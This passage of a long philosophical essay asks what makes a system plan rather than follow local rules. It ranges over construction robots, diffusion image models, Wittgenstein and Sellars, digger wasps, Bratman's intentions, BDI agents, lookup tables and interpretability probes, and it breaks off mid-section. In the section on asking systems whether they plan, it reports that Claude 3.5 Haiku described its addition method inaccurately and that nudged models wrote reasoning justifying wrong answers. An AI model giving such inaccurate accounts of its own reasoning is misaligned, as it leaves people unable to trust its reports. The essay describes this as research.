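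The safety checks are the same for every structure and depend only on what is nearby. But the robot also consults a map of the finished heights, which existed before the first brick was laid and helps determine where every brick goes, so the map is a plan by the definition used here. The robot works locally only in that it can't sense what the rest of the team is doing or how much has been built elsewhere.

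The map helps with some disturbances. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* reports that the robots recovered from unexpected changes to a structure during construction. If someone takes a brick away, a passing robot can detect that the stack is shorter than the map requires. An extra brick is harder to handle because the robots' rules only add bricks, so at best it stays where it is, like the stray mark under the stored list.

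The foresight in TERMES therefore comes first from the user, who wants a certain structure, and then from the compiler, which works out in advance how to keep robots from blocking each other. The robots act on the results of both. Petersen also describes models that use no map. In one from 1993, Karsai and Penzes simulated comb-building wasps as agents that wander at random, remember nothing and respond to only ten local situations. That system runs entirely on local rules, but its designers can't simply give it a blueprint. Researchers are still working on how to choose rules that produce a wanted result. Slezak (2026), in *Systematic Design of Local Rules for Directing Emergent Structure in Bottom-Up Systems*, offers a general approach to "programming emergence" without a central controller.

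### Pictures pieced together from patches

It is much harder to tell how far ahead an AI image generator looks, because nobody wrote its rules by hand. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. If a model learned this task perfectly from a finite set of pictures, it could never produce anything new. Write $x$ for the noisy image at some moment, $y$ for a picture in the training set $D$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. The ideal correction to $x$ depends on

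$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in D}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\right)W_t(y\mid x)$$

where $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y$. Each training picture pulls the image towards itself, in proportion to that probability. As $x$ gets closer to one of them, that picture's probability rises and it pulls harder, until the image ends up as a copy of it.

Real models do make new pictures, so something must be stopping them from learning the ideal correction. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which correct each pixel using only the patch of the image around it and treat a patch in much the same way wherever it appears. With these two limits built into the equation, the probability $W$ applies to patches instead of whole pictures, and it can differ from pixel to pixel. One region may end up with a patch from one training picture while a distant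 region ends up with a patch from another. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit their immediate surroundings.

Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could only reproduce those two. A local learner with three-by-three patches can produce a huge number of others, in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the patch centred on it. A chequerboard of single pixels meets this condition if it has an even number of pixels per side and its edges wrap round. Each black pixel has four black pixels at its corners and four white ones at its sides, so its patch has five black pixels and four white ones.

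The theory does well on the networks it was built for. Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and a trained network the same initial noise and compared the two pictures. The median $r^2$, where 1 is a perfect match, was roughly 0.9 to 0.96 across four standard sets of small images. They did have to take the patch size at each stage from the trained networks. It started large and shrank, so the networks settled coarse structure before detail.

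The equations even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process a patch is less than about five pixels wide, so the network forms a leg in one part of the picture without information about how many legs are elsewhere. As with the stray mark on the chequerboard, each part fits its neighbours but the whole is wrong.

But these were small images and simple networks. Many image generators also use "attention", which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. On one set of small images, the theory's match with a network of this kind fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the equation that can only copy training pictures. In many cases, the network with attention seemed to form a recognisable object from the muddle that the local theory predicted. So we can't conclude from the theory that image generators in general work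 without foresight, and there is some evidence that larger ones settle a layout early on.

Nobody foresaw the individual pictures that the purely local networks make. The people who made the training pictures knew what those looked like, and training adjusted the network to recover them from noise. But unlike the lizard, a new picture was never anyone's target. Kamb and Ganguli trace its novelty to the network's imperfect performance of the task it was trained to do.

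### Conforming to a rule and following it

On a clean sheet, the local-rule program's marks fit both the instruction "draw a chequerboard" and the instruction "fill this cell unless the cell to the left or above is filled". After the stray mark, they fit only the second. But fitting an instruction doesn't show that the program follows it, since a falling stone fits the law of gravity without following it.

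Ludwig Wittgenstein explores the difference in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to write the series of even numbers and gets it right up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one rule. Wittgenstein adds that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. He sees rule-following as a practice that people learn and can get wrong.

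A rule-follower doesn't have to deliberate. Wittgenstein says that he obeys a rule "blindly", without choosing at each step. So the program's lack of deliberation doesn't by itself show that it isn't following a rule. Unlike the stone, it also has a stored instruction that produces each mark. But it seems to have no way of being mistaken about its rule. If a memory fault changed the instruction to "fill this cell unless the cell to the left is filled", the program would draw vertical stripes as steadily as it drew the original pattern. Someone would have to know which rule it was supposed to have in order to call the stripes an error.

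Wilfrid Sellars, in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), argued that there is something between merely conforming to a rule and obeying one. If people had to understand the rules of a language before they could learn to speak it, they would first need another language in which to understand those rules, and the same would be true of that language. So there must be a way to behave in a pattern *because of* the pattern without having it in mind.

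Sellars's example is the dance with which a bee directs other bees to flowers. Each turn and wiggle fits into the dance because bees inherited the movements from ancestors who benefited from the dance as a whole. No bee has to intend the dance. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. In a 1974 passage that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced" while contrary tendencies have died out, and not because anyone intended the pattern.

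The lizard fits this definition closely if we count training as reinforcement. Each cell updates as it does because, during training, rules that produced something closer to a lizard replaced rules that did not. The whole picture therefore helps explain each small step, though only through the history of the rule. This weakens one argument for giving planning programs a special status, which was that the whole picture explains the individual marks only in their case.

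The other systems fit less well. The chequerboard rule has no history of reinforcement, but if a programmer chose it for its result, the chequerboard still explains why the program has that rule. If the rule had been typed in at random, the program would merely conform to the pattern. Training reinforced the patch-based image generators for recovering pictures of ordinary trousers, which helps to explain why the trousers they draw have legs at all. The three-legged trousers are a by-product that training did not reinforce. RAP's paintings also show patterns, but Moura says that he gave it no composition to achieve, so no particular pattern explains its strokes. The middle category isn't needed for the TERMES robots, because a stored representation of the structure guides them directly.

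Pattern-governed behaviour can also be right or wrong in a modest sense. Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. A clock ought to chime at the right time, and we can criticise it if it doesn't, even though it performs no actions. In the same way, the program's picture of a lizard would be wrong if it grew back with two tails. The program therefore has a standard to meet, but one set by the people who trained it.

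### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the usual example of an animal that follows its rules even when they don't help. In the popular version, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to pull it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She once did this forty times. Each step triggers the next in a fixed chain, although the sequence looks like forethought.

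The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. In the experiment, as with the stray mark, someone interferes with the work to see whether the worker goes wrong.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp over several days. In each trial they described, she repeated the routine at most seven times before dragging her prey straight in. A popular biology book of 1931 gave both results in one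 paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer whose 1963 retelling Dennett and Hofstadter quoted, included only Fabre's forty repetitions.

Later studies also found mixed results. In 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of thirty-one wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner found in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so they would have to learn a new manoeuvre to leave out the visit. Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck.

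The wasps' flexibility doesn't show that they had foresight, since a rule such as "after several failed visits, leave out the visit" would also break the loop. The ethologist Gerard Baerends explained the behaviour of another digger wasp by supposing that an internal state makes a limited group of actions available, so that one can replace another. This also fits Sellars's category, since natural selection could have favoured a flexible routine.

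Another of Baerends's findings is harder to explain by local rules alone. His wasps looked after several nests at once. He changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that what a wasp found when she visited without food affected how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Her hunting depended on something she could no longer see. This doesn't establish that she had a plan, because remembering how hungry a larva was is not the same as representing a well-fed one. But a local-rule system, as defined here, can't account for this part of her behaviour.

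Keijzer also asks why people kept repeating a story that the evidence had never clearly supported. He hypothesises that we sort things into agents and mechanisms very quickly, and that a creature stops looking like an agent once an experimenter can control it completely. This may also apply to the spoiled chequerboard. One mark in the right place makes the local-rule program look like a mere mechanism, while the list program seems to have kept to its task. But someone who changed one entry in the stored list would control the list program just as completely.

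## Planning: what a plan must do to count

Someone who credits the planning program with a purpose, and the local-rule program with none, is relying on an argument like this one:

1. If a representation of an end causes something to bring that end about, it acts for a purpose.
2. A plan is a representation of an end.
3. This program's plan causes its picture.
4. Therefore, this program acts for a purpose.

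The conclusion concerns structure only. It leaves open whether the purpose belongs to the program or to its maker.

### Three premises, two of them in trouble

To support the conclusion, premise 1 must be the claim that an action is purposeful if a representation of its end is among its causes. People often reverse this and say that every purposeful action has such a cause. The reversed claim doesn't support the conclusion, because the planning program might share this one feature of purposeful action without acting for a purpose.

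The stronger claim is false as it stands. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it on purpose. Similarly, loading the table for a chequerboard could overheat a program's pen controller, and the faulty controller could happen to jerk the pen through a chequerboard. The stored picture would have caused the drawing, and the two would match, but the program wouldn't have carried out its plan, because changing the entry for one square wouldn't have changed that square in the drawing. So the content of the representation has to guide the act. Philosophers disagree about how to define this kind of guidance in general, but in a hand-written program anyone can trace how an entry leads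 to a mark.

Premise 2 is false of some plans, such as stored lists of pen movements and AARON's colour scripts, which don't represent the picture at all. Even a plan that represents the whole picture may not represent it as a goal. A program might store a chequerboard as a record of yesterday's drawing, as a forecast of what another machine will draw, or as a pattern to avoid because the customer already has one. The sixty-four entries are the same in each case, and they represent a goal only if the program uses them as one.

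Premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular program. We can settle it for the chequerboard programs by reading their code, but for a trained network we need experiments. So the philosophical difficulty is in the first two premises, which both raise the question of how a program must use a stored picture for that picture to work as an aim.

### What an intention does that a file does not

The philosopher Michael Bratman answered a similar question about people in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are partial plans to which a person is committed, not just desires combined with beliefs, and that we can recognise them by their role in her later thinking. He summarises this role in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), where he says that earlier plans settle questions about the future, and so they raise the problem of how to carry them out, rule out some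 solutions and guide action.

When a painter decides to paint a shop sign on Saturday, the decision settles which day she'll do it, so she stops weighing Saturday against Sunday. It also gives her a new problem to solve, because she now has to get a ladder by Friday. If a friend invites her to the coast on Saturday, she can want to go, but she can't sensibly intend both to go and to paint the sign. The decision also lasts, so she doesn't reconsider it every morning, though she would if the forecast changed to heavy rain.

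Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays, adds that plans usually start out incomplete and that a planner must fill them in when the time comes. The painter doesn't need to know on Tuesday which brush she will use. According to the review, Bratman regards these requirements as demands of rationality, so someone who ignores them is reasoning badly about what to do.

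There is some experimental evidence that people commit themselves in this way without being told to. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had people navigate a two-dimensional game towards two equally desirable destinations. Across four experiments, the players showed signs of commitment that a purely desire-driven agent did not, including "goal perseverance", the persistent pursuit of a destination. A desire-driven agent has no reason of its own to stay with an earlier choice, because it weighs its desires again at each step.

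A picture file in a folder does none of this. It settles nothing, and it can be stored with many incompatible pictures without conflict. But the words "paint sign, Saturday" in the painter's diary do nothing by themselves either. They matter because of how she uses them, so we have to look at how the program uses the file.

The planning chequerboard program has only part of what Bratman describes. Its table settles the colour of every square. The program also does a little reasoning about means if it, rather than the programmer, calculates the quickest route for the pen. But the table rules out no rival drawing, because the program never considers one, and the program cannot abandon the plan.

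### Software with beliefs, goals and intentions

AI researchers turned Bratman's account into specifications for software, usually called "belief-desire-intention", or BDI. In such a program, a belief is a stored entry about how things are, a goal is an outcome to aim at, and an intention is an outcome or course of action the program has committed to. How these entries affect each other is what matters here, and the labels don't show that the program has beliefs in the full human sense.

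In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientist Philip Cohen and his co-author Levesque analysed intention by asking when an agent may drop its goals. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal under certain other conditions, as the painter might if the shop closed down.

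Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals over time. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff treated intention as separate from both, which is closer to Bratman's view. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of events open to the agent. Goals select some of the branches the agent believes possible, and intentions select some of those. The agent must believe it could achieve its goals, and its intentions must be consistent with each other.

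They then define three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the outcome is still one of its goals. For an outcome $\varphi$, the rule for the single-minded agent is

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inev}\,\Diamond\varphi)\supset \mathrm{inev}\Big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inev}\,\Diamond\varphi)\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\lor\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{opt}\,\Diamond\varphi)\big)\Big)$$

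Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", "inev" means "on every branch", and "opt" means "on at least one branch". In words, an agent that intends $\varphi$ to come about whatever happens keeps this intention until it believes $\varphi$ or stops believing that any branch leads to $\varphi$.

Suppose such a program has the goal of drawing a chequerboard on a five-by-five sheet, and either of two boards would do. In board A, thirteen squares are black, including the corners, and in board B the other twelve are black. The pen can't erase. After the program has chosen A but before it draws anything, someone marks row 1, column 2.

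| Moment | Beliefs | Intention | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Every square is white | Draw board A | Works out a route for the pen; rejects the option of a black border, which would spoil A |
| After the stray mark | Row 1, column 2 is black, but A needs it white | Drops A as impossible | Looks for another way to make a chequerboard |
| New plan | The stray mark belongs to B | Draw board B | Fills the eleven other squares that B needs |
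| Finish | The sheet matches B | None | Stops |

The same stray mark left the earlier stored-list program with one wrong square and the local-rule program with fourteen. This program ended with none because it could switch to another plan that served the same goal. It would have failed if the mark had come after the pen filled the top left corner, because the filled corner rules out B and the mark rules out A.

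What the program does also depends on its kind of commitment. A blindly committed program would go on intending to draw A. If the user withdrew the request for a chequerboard halfway through the drawing, and the program dropped the goal, an open-minded program would stop, while a single-minded one would finish the board.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, assuming that no agent holds an intention forever. Whether it really succeeds depends on whether its beliefs are true. A drawing program that can't see the paper could easily record a picture as finished when its pen was dry and the sheet was still blank.

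A program may fall short of these specifications, but *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a real mobile robot that stored its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and could reason about them. It could start acting when its plans were only partly worked out.

The software still differs from Bratman's painter in that she can break the demands of rationality, for example by promising her Saturday to two people. In the logic, consistency is an axiom, so an agent that meets the specification can't have conflicting intentions. A person who happened never to make conflicting plans would still have intentions, so this difference can't be what disqualifies the program, though someone might take it to show that the agent isn't subject to a demand at all.

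### A piano roll and a print queue

A player piano plays from a roll of punched paper. The roll exists before the music and causes it, and changing one hole changes one note, so the roll passes the test that the overheated controller failed. It is a plan by the earlier definition, but it has almost none of the roles that Bratman describes. It fixes which note comes next, but the piano never works out how to produce a note, has no competing tunes to exclude, and keeps playing at the same pace if a string has snapped.

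Kaelbling (1987) says in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that a robot is not reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its operations are having their intended effects. She allows that this is acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. A well-kept player piano is a good example of such a setting.

A print queue does slightly better. It holds documents until the printer is free, and if the paper runs out, it keeps the current document and resumes when someone fills the tray, which looks like persistence. The printer's software also converts each page into dots as a means to printing it, though it does this by a fixed procedure. But the queue never rejects a document because it conflicts with another, and when one disappears from the queue unprinted, it is usually because someone cancelled it. The queue will print a letter accepting a job and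 then a letter to the same employer declining it. It puts one after the other because the printer can't print both at once, not because the letters have conflicting aims.

So premise 2 can be repaired by saying that a plan represents an end to the degree that the program uses it roughly as people use intentions. The repaired argument applies to the program that switched boards but not to the piano roll. A harder problem is that another program could behave in exactly the same way as the one that switched boards without planning anything.

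### Turning a planner into a table

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner should do all its work in advance. An ordinary plan is a sequence of steps from one starting situation to one result. A "universal plan" starts from the goal alone and gives a reaction for every situation that might arise on the way. If something unexpected happens, the robot looks up the reaction for its new situation. Schoppers noted in his thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), that such plans are closely related to production systems, collections of condition-action rules like those in the early AARON.

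For example, each of the twenty-five squares on the five-by-five sheet is black or white, so there are $2^{25}$, or 33,554,432, possible sheets. We could show each one to the program that switched boards and record its next move. The program can fill one of the twenty-five squares or stop, so five bits are enough for each entry. The whole table takes 20,971,520 bytes, less than many uncompressed photographs. We could then delete the planner and run the pen from the table. The pen would still switch from A to B when it met the stray mark.

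These rules aren't local, because each one depends on the whole sheet. But they are condition-action rules, and none of them refers to a chequerboard. If the planner had a purpose and the table has none, we seem to have removed a purpose without changing any of the marks.

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg replied that the method can't work for interesting problems because the tables get too big. With $n$ two-way sensors there are $2^n$ situations. If the robot can combine any of $a$ possible actions, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ universal plans. A circuit might compress the table, but there are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits with $g$ gates, so there are too few small circuits to represent most of the plans. A typical universal plan therefore needs around $2^n$ gates, and each extra sensor doubles that number. An eight-by-eight sheet already has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ states,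 and AARON's 1979 grid of 90 by 160 cells would have more than $10^{4334}$ even if each cell held only one of two values.

Ginsberg also gives an example that the table seems to handle badly. Schoppers had imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them about. Ginsberg says that after the baby had moved his first block twice, he would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. His advice is "to look, to think, and only then to leap". He denies only that a robot can prepare for every case, not that it can prepare for the reasonably likely ones.

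Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that a universal plan stores reactions for classes of situations, using more space to save time. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, argued that the counting argument shows only that *arbitrary* functions need huge circuits. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a system can exploit.

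To prove the point, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. His example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about $10^{56}$ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. It has no internal model of the scene. It moves a few markers around an image, finds a block with the right label, clears away whatever is on top, and puts the block in place. It never represents how the other blocks are arranged, since this makes no difference to what it should do. The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which had direct access to the data about the blocks, so the comparison makes Blockhead look somewhat simpler than it is. But the chequerboard also supports Chapman, because a rule that fills a square when its row and column numbers add up to an even number replaces millions of entries.

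The size of the table explains why engineers build planners, but not why a planner would have a purpose that its table lacked, so the argument from planning still fails.

A better reply concerns memory. Suppose that the program chose between A and B at random last night and hasn't started drawing. The sheet is blank either way, and the table has only one entry for a blank sheet, so the table can't carry over the decision. Bratman says that intentions do carry decisions over. Chapman makes a similar point about Pengi, an earlier program that he wrote with Philip Agre. Pengi kept some information from moment to moment, so it could act differently on identical sensor readings, which a universal plan can't do. We could double the table and add a stored value for "A" or "B", but that value would settle the choice and persist, which is part of what we were trying to remove.

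### Block's machine

This gap closes if the table covers the whole history instead of the present moment. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, for conversation instead of drawing, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers would list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin that way, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

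Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, and yet only one of them might be intelligent.

The list would contain about $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. The table-size argument was a good reply to Schoppers as an engineer, but it is irrelevant here.

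The machine doesn't have to be limited to words either. Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many possible series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A drawing machine that looked at our small sheet ten times would need about $1.8\times10^{75}$ entries. It could keep to last night's decision without storing it as a decision, as long as the history included whatever had led to it.

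Block denies the objection that psychologism is prejudiced in favour of minds like ours. He agrees that if we met Martians who behaved as we do but whose thinking worked differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His view rules out some kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. He admits he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

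Block makes his argument about intelligence, but it seems, if anything, easier to make about purpose, because we already distinguish what people are doing by the mental causes of their movements. In a passage reproduced in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he observes that the motions of throwing might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get the ants off.

### If behaviour decides, and if process decides

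Suppose first that purpose depends only on behaviour, including what a system would do if someone disturbed it. Then the planner and the lookup table that matches it have the same purpose, or neither has one. Planning is often the only practical way to produce purposeful behaviour, but it matters only for the behaviour it produces. Premise 1 might still be true, but the contrast with local-rule programs would no longer depend on planning, and a rule that reliably regrew a damaged lizard might have a purpose just as a planner might. An objection to this view is that it implies that a big enough version of Block's machine would have purposes, and so would a drawing machine that only looked up its next move.

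If purpose depends on inner process, planning can affect whether a program has a purpose, and the argument remains relevant. But nobody could establish that purpose just by watching the program. It would also be hard to say when a purpose disappears. Ginsberg discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that some entries in the table could be instructions to plan. Such a system would look up its reactions to familiar situations and plan for the rest, much as an experienced painter no longer thinks about how to hold the brush. If every looked-up move lacked a purpose, most of what skilled people do would lack one too.

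The painter's case suggests an answer, because she doesn't plan her grip, yet it serves an aim that she has now and could change. The planning program's goal of a chequerboard explains what the program would do on all 33,554,432 sheets. If the goal were stripes instead, all these reactions would change to suit. To make the same change in the compiled table, someone would have to rewrite the entries one at a time or run the planner again. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* draws a similar distinction between acting to achieve an explicit goal and reacting in a way that has a goal implicit in it. The chequerboard helps to explain the table's entries only because a planner with that goal once produced them, and in this respect the table resembles the trained lizard.

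This is a reason to prefer the inner-process view if we are asking, as Marx did about the architect, whether a representation of the result governs the work while it's going on. It won't persuade someone who thinks purpose is only a pattern in behaviour, because they can accept every fact about the two programs and still deny that the difference between them is one of purpose.

### The conditions on a plan

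On the inner-process view, a plan has to meet four conditions before it supports the claim that a program acts for a purpose.

A plan has to represent the outcome, though the representation can be sketchy. For the program that switched boards, "a chequerboard of either kind" was enough, because the program could identify which sheets would fit that description.

It has to cause the act, and do so through what it represents. The overheated controller fails here.

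The program also has to adapt its means to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The TERMES robots adjust their means a little to suit the height of the stacks, but the stored-list program never does.

Finally, the program must be able to revise the plan when it has reason to, and must otherwise keep it. The TERMES map fails this condition because the robots can't change it. A program that planned afresh at every step would also fail, because no plan would guide its later steps. The program doesn't have to use its ability to revise, so a plan carried out unchanged still counts.

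The compiled table behaves as if it met the last two conditions, but it fails the first. The finished boards appear in it only as situations where the pen should stop, and no other entry refers to them.

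## How to find out whether a system plans

Anyone who reads the planning chequerboard program's code can see that it has a plan. But a trained neural network is a very large set of numbers, none of them labelled as part of a plan, so researchers have to experiment on the network while it runs to find out whether it represents an outcome beforehand and whether that representation guides what it does.

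### Why results and explanations prove little

A good picture doesn't show that a program planned it, since the two chequerboard programs drew identical sheets. The same is true of poems. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might choose a rhyming word before it starts a line and write towards it, or it might write the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end. The finished couplet could be the same either way.

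Asking the system whether it plans doesn't help much. Researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the model's internal activity, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

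A statement made beforehand can mislead too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which researchers nudged language models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote out reasoning that justified that answer before giving it. Maar and colleagues infer that the model must already have been considering the answer while it wrote the reasoning. If so, the model had something like a plan that was different from the reasoning it wrote out.

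### Reading the state and changing it

The first method is *probing*. At any moment, a network's activity at a given place is a list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe uses that list to predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as the last word of the next line:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

A probe uses weights $W$ and constants $b$ to score each possible outcome from the network's activity $h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers run the network many times, record $h$ early in each run along with the eventual outcome, and adjust $W$ and $b$ until the predictions are as accurate as possible. They then test the probe on new runs. If it still predicts well, the early activity contained information about the outcome.

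Being able to predict a system's later outputs with a probe does not by itself show that the system plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task needs no planning. Similarly, the local-rule chequerboard program alternates colours along the pen's path, so a probe that received the colour of the last square drawn could predict the colour of the square ten moves later, even though the program does not represent that later square.

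A probe may also pick up information that the network never uses. In Anscombe's example, a detective has an accurate list of what a shopper buys, and anyone could use it to predict what is in the bag. But crossing out an item on the shopper's own list would change what he bought, while crossing one out on the detective's list would not.

In the second method, the *intervention test*, researchers change the suspected plan inside the network, leave the input alone, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They may copy in activity from another run (patching) or add a list of numbers that pushes the activity towards a chosen outcome (steering). The new behaviour has to fit the changed plan, because a hard enough push will disturb any network. Random pushes of a similar size should be much worse at producing that behaviour.

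Changing something inside a program and seeing later squares change doesn't prove that the program plans. If someone made the local-rule program misread one black square as white, all the later squares would come out in the opposite colour. A probe would have predicted this, yet the program would still have no plan. Each square depends on the one before it, so nobody can use the misreading to change the tenth square without also changing the nine before it. In the planning program, changing one entry in the table changes only one square.

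Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning in language models. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", but this isn't backward planning if the model would have written "is" anyway.

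The choice between "a" and "an" is a small example that can meet both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the noun that follows it, "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. Only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the internal features that represented the coming noun made the models worse at producing "an". When a model had got the article wrong, making those features five times stronger often corrected it. This is planning only a word or two ahead, but it shows a later word affecting the choice of an earlier one.

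### Routes through a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest case of a longer plan comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck permanently, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network's designers hadn't built in any model of what its moves would do. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, which looked like planning but might have come from complicated rules of thumb.

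Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans that influence its actions and evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences. They trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, if ever. Another set predicted the direction in which the next box would leave the square. Each probe received just 32 numbers from the matching place in the network and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could do little computation of its own. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead.

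The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the arrows first traced an obvious route that wouldn't work, then shifted to a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network had fifteen rounds of computation, and its predictions became more accurate over those rounds. We would expect this if the network were improving a plan before acting on it, but the evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from individual examples.

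For the intervention test, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the next step. Mathematically, they just added the probe's own weights for the wanted reading, $w_k$, to the activity at the relevant square:

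$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They did this in 200 puzzles where the player had two routes and 200 where a box did. An attempt counted as a success only if the network still solved the puzzle and took the longer route. The table gives the success rate at each of the network's three layers, along with the rate for random weights of similar size.

| Layer | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
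|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did better than one might expect, and their success varied widely between sets. With only two routes, almost any disturbance of the short one may sometimes send the player along the other. But the gap is large in every row for the player, and in the deeper layers for the box. A more serious limitation is that the researchers repeated the "never" part of the intervention at every move. The experiment therefore shows that the network acts on its current plan, but it doesn't show that a plan altered once at the start would last.

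Training provides further evidence. During the first 50 million moves of practice, versions of the network from which probes could read better plans also tended to gain more from extra time. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a second game, but they leave open whether such networks learn to plan in general. The case that this network plans is strong, because it represents where the boxes will go, acts on that representation and revises it, which meets most of the conditions for a plan set out earlier.

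### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's 2025 study of rhyming used the same combination of reading and changing. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, picking "rabbit" only at the end of the line because it rhymed and made sense.

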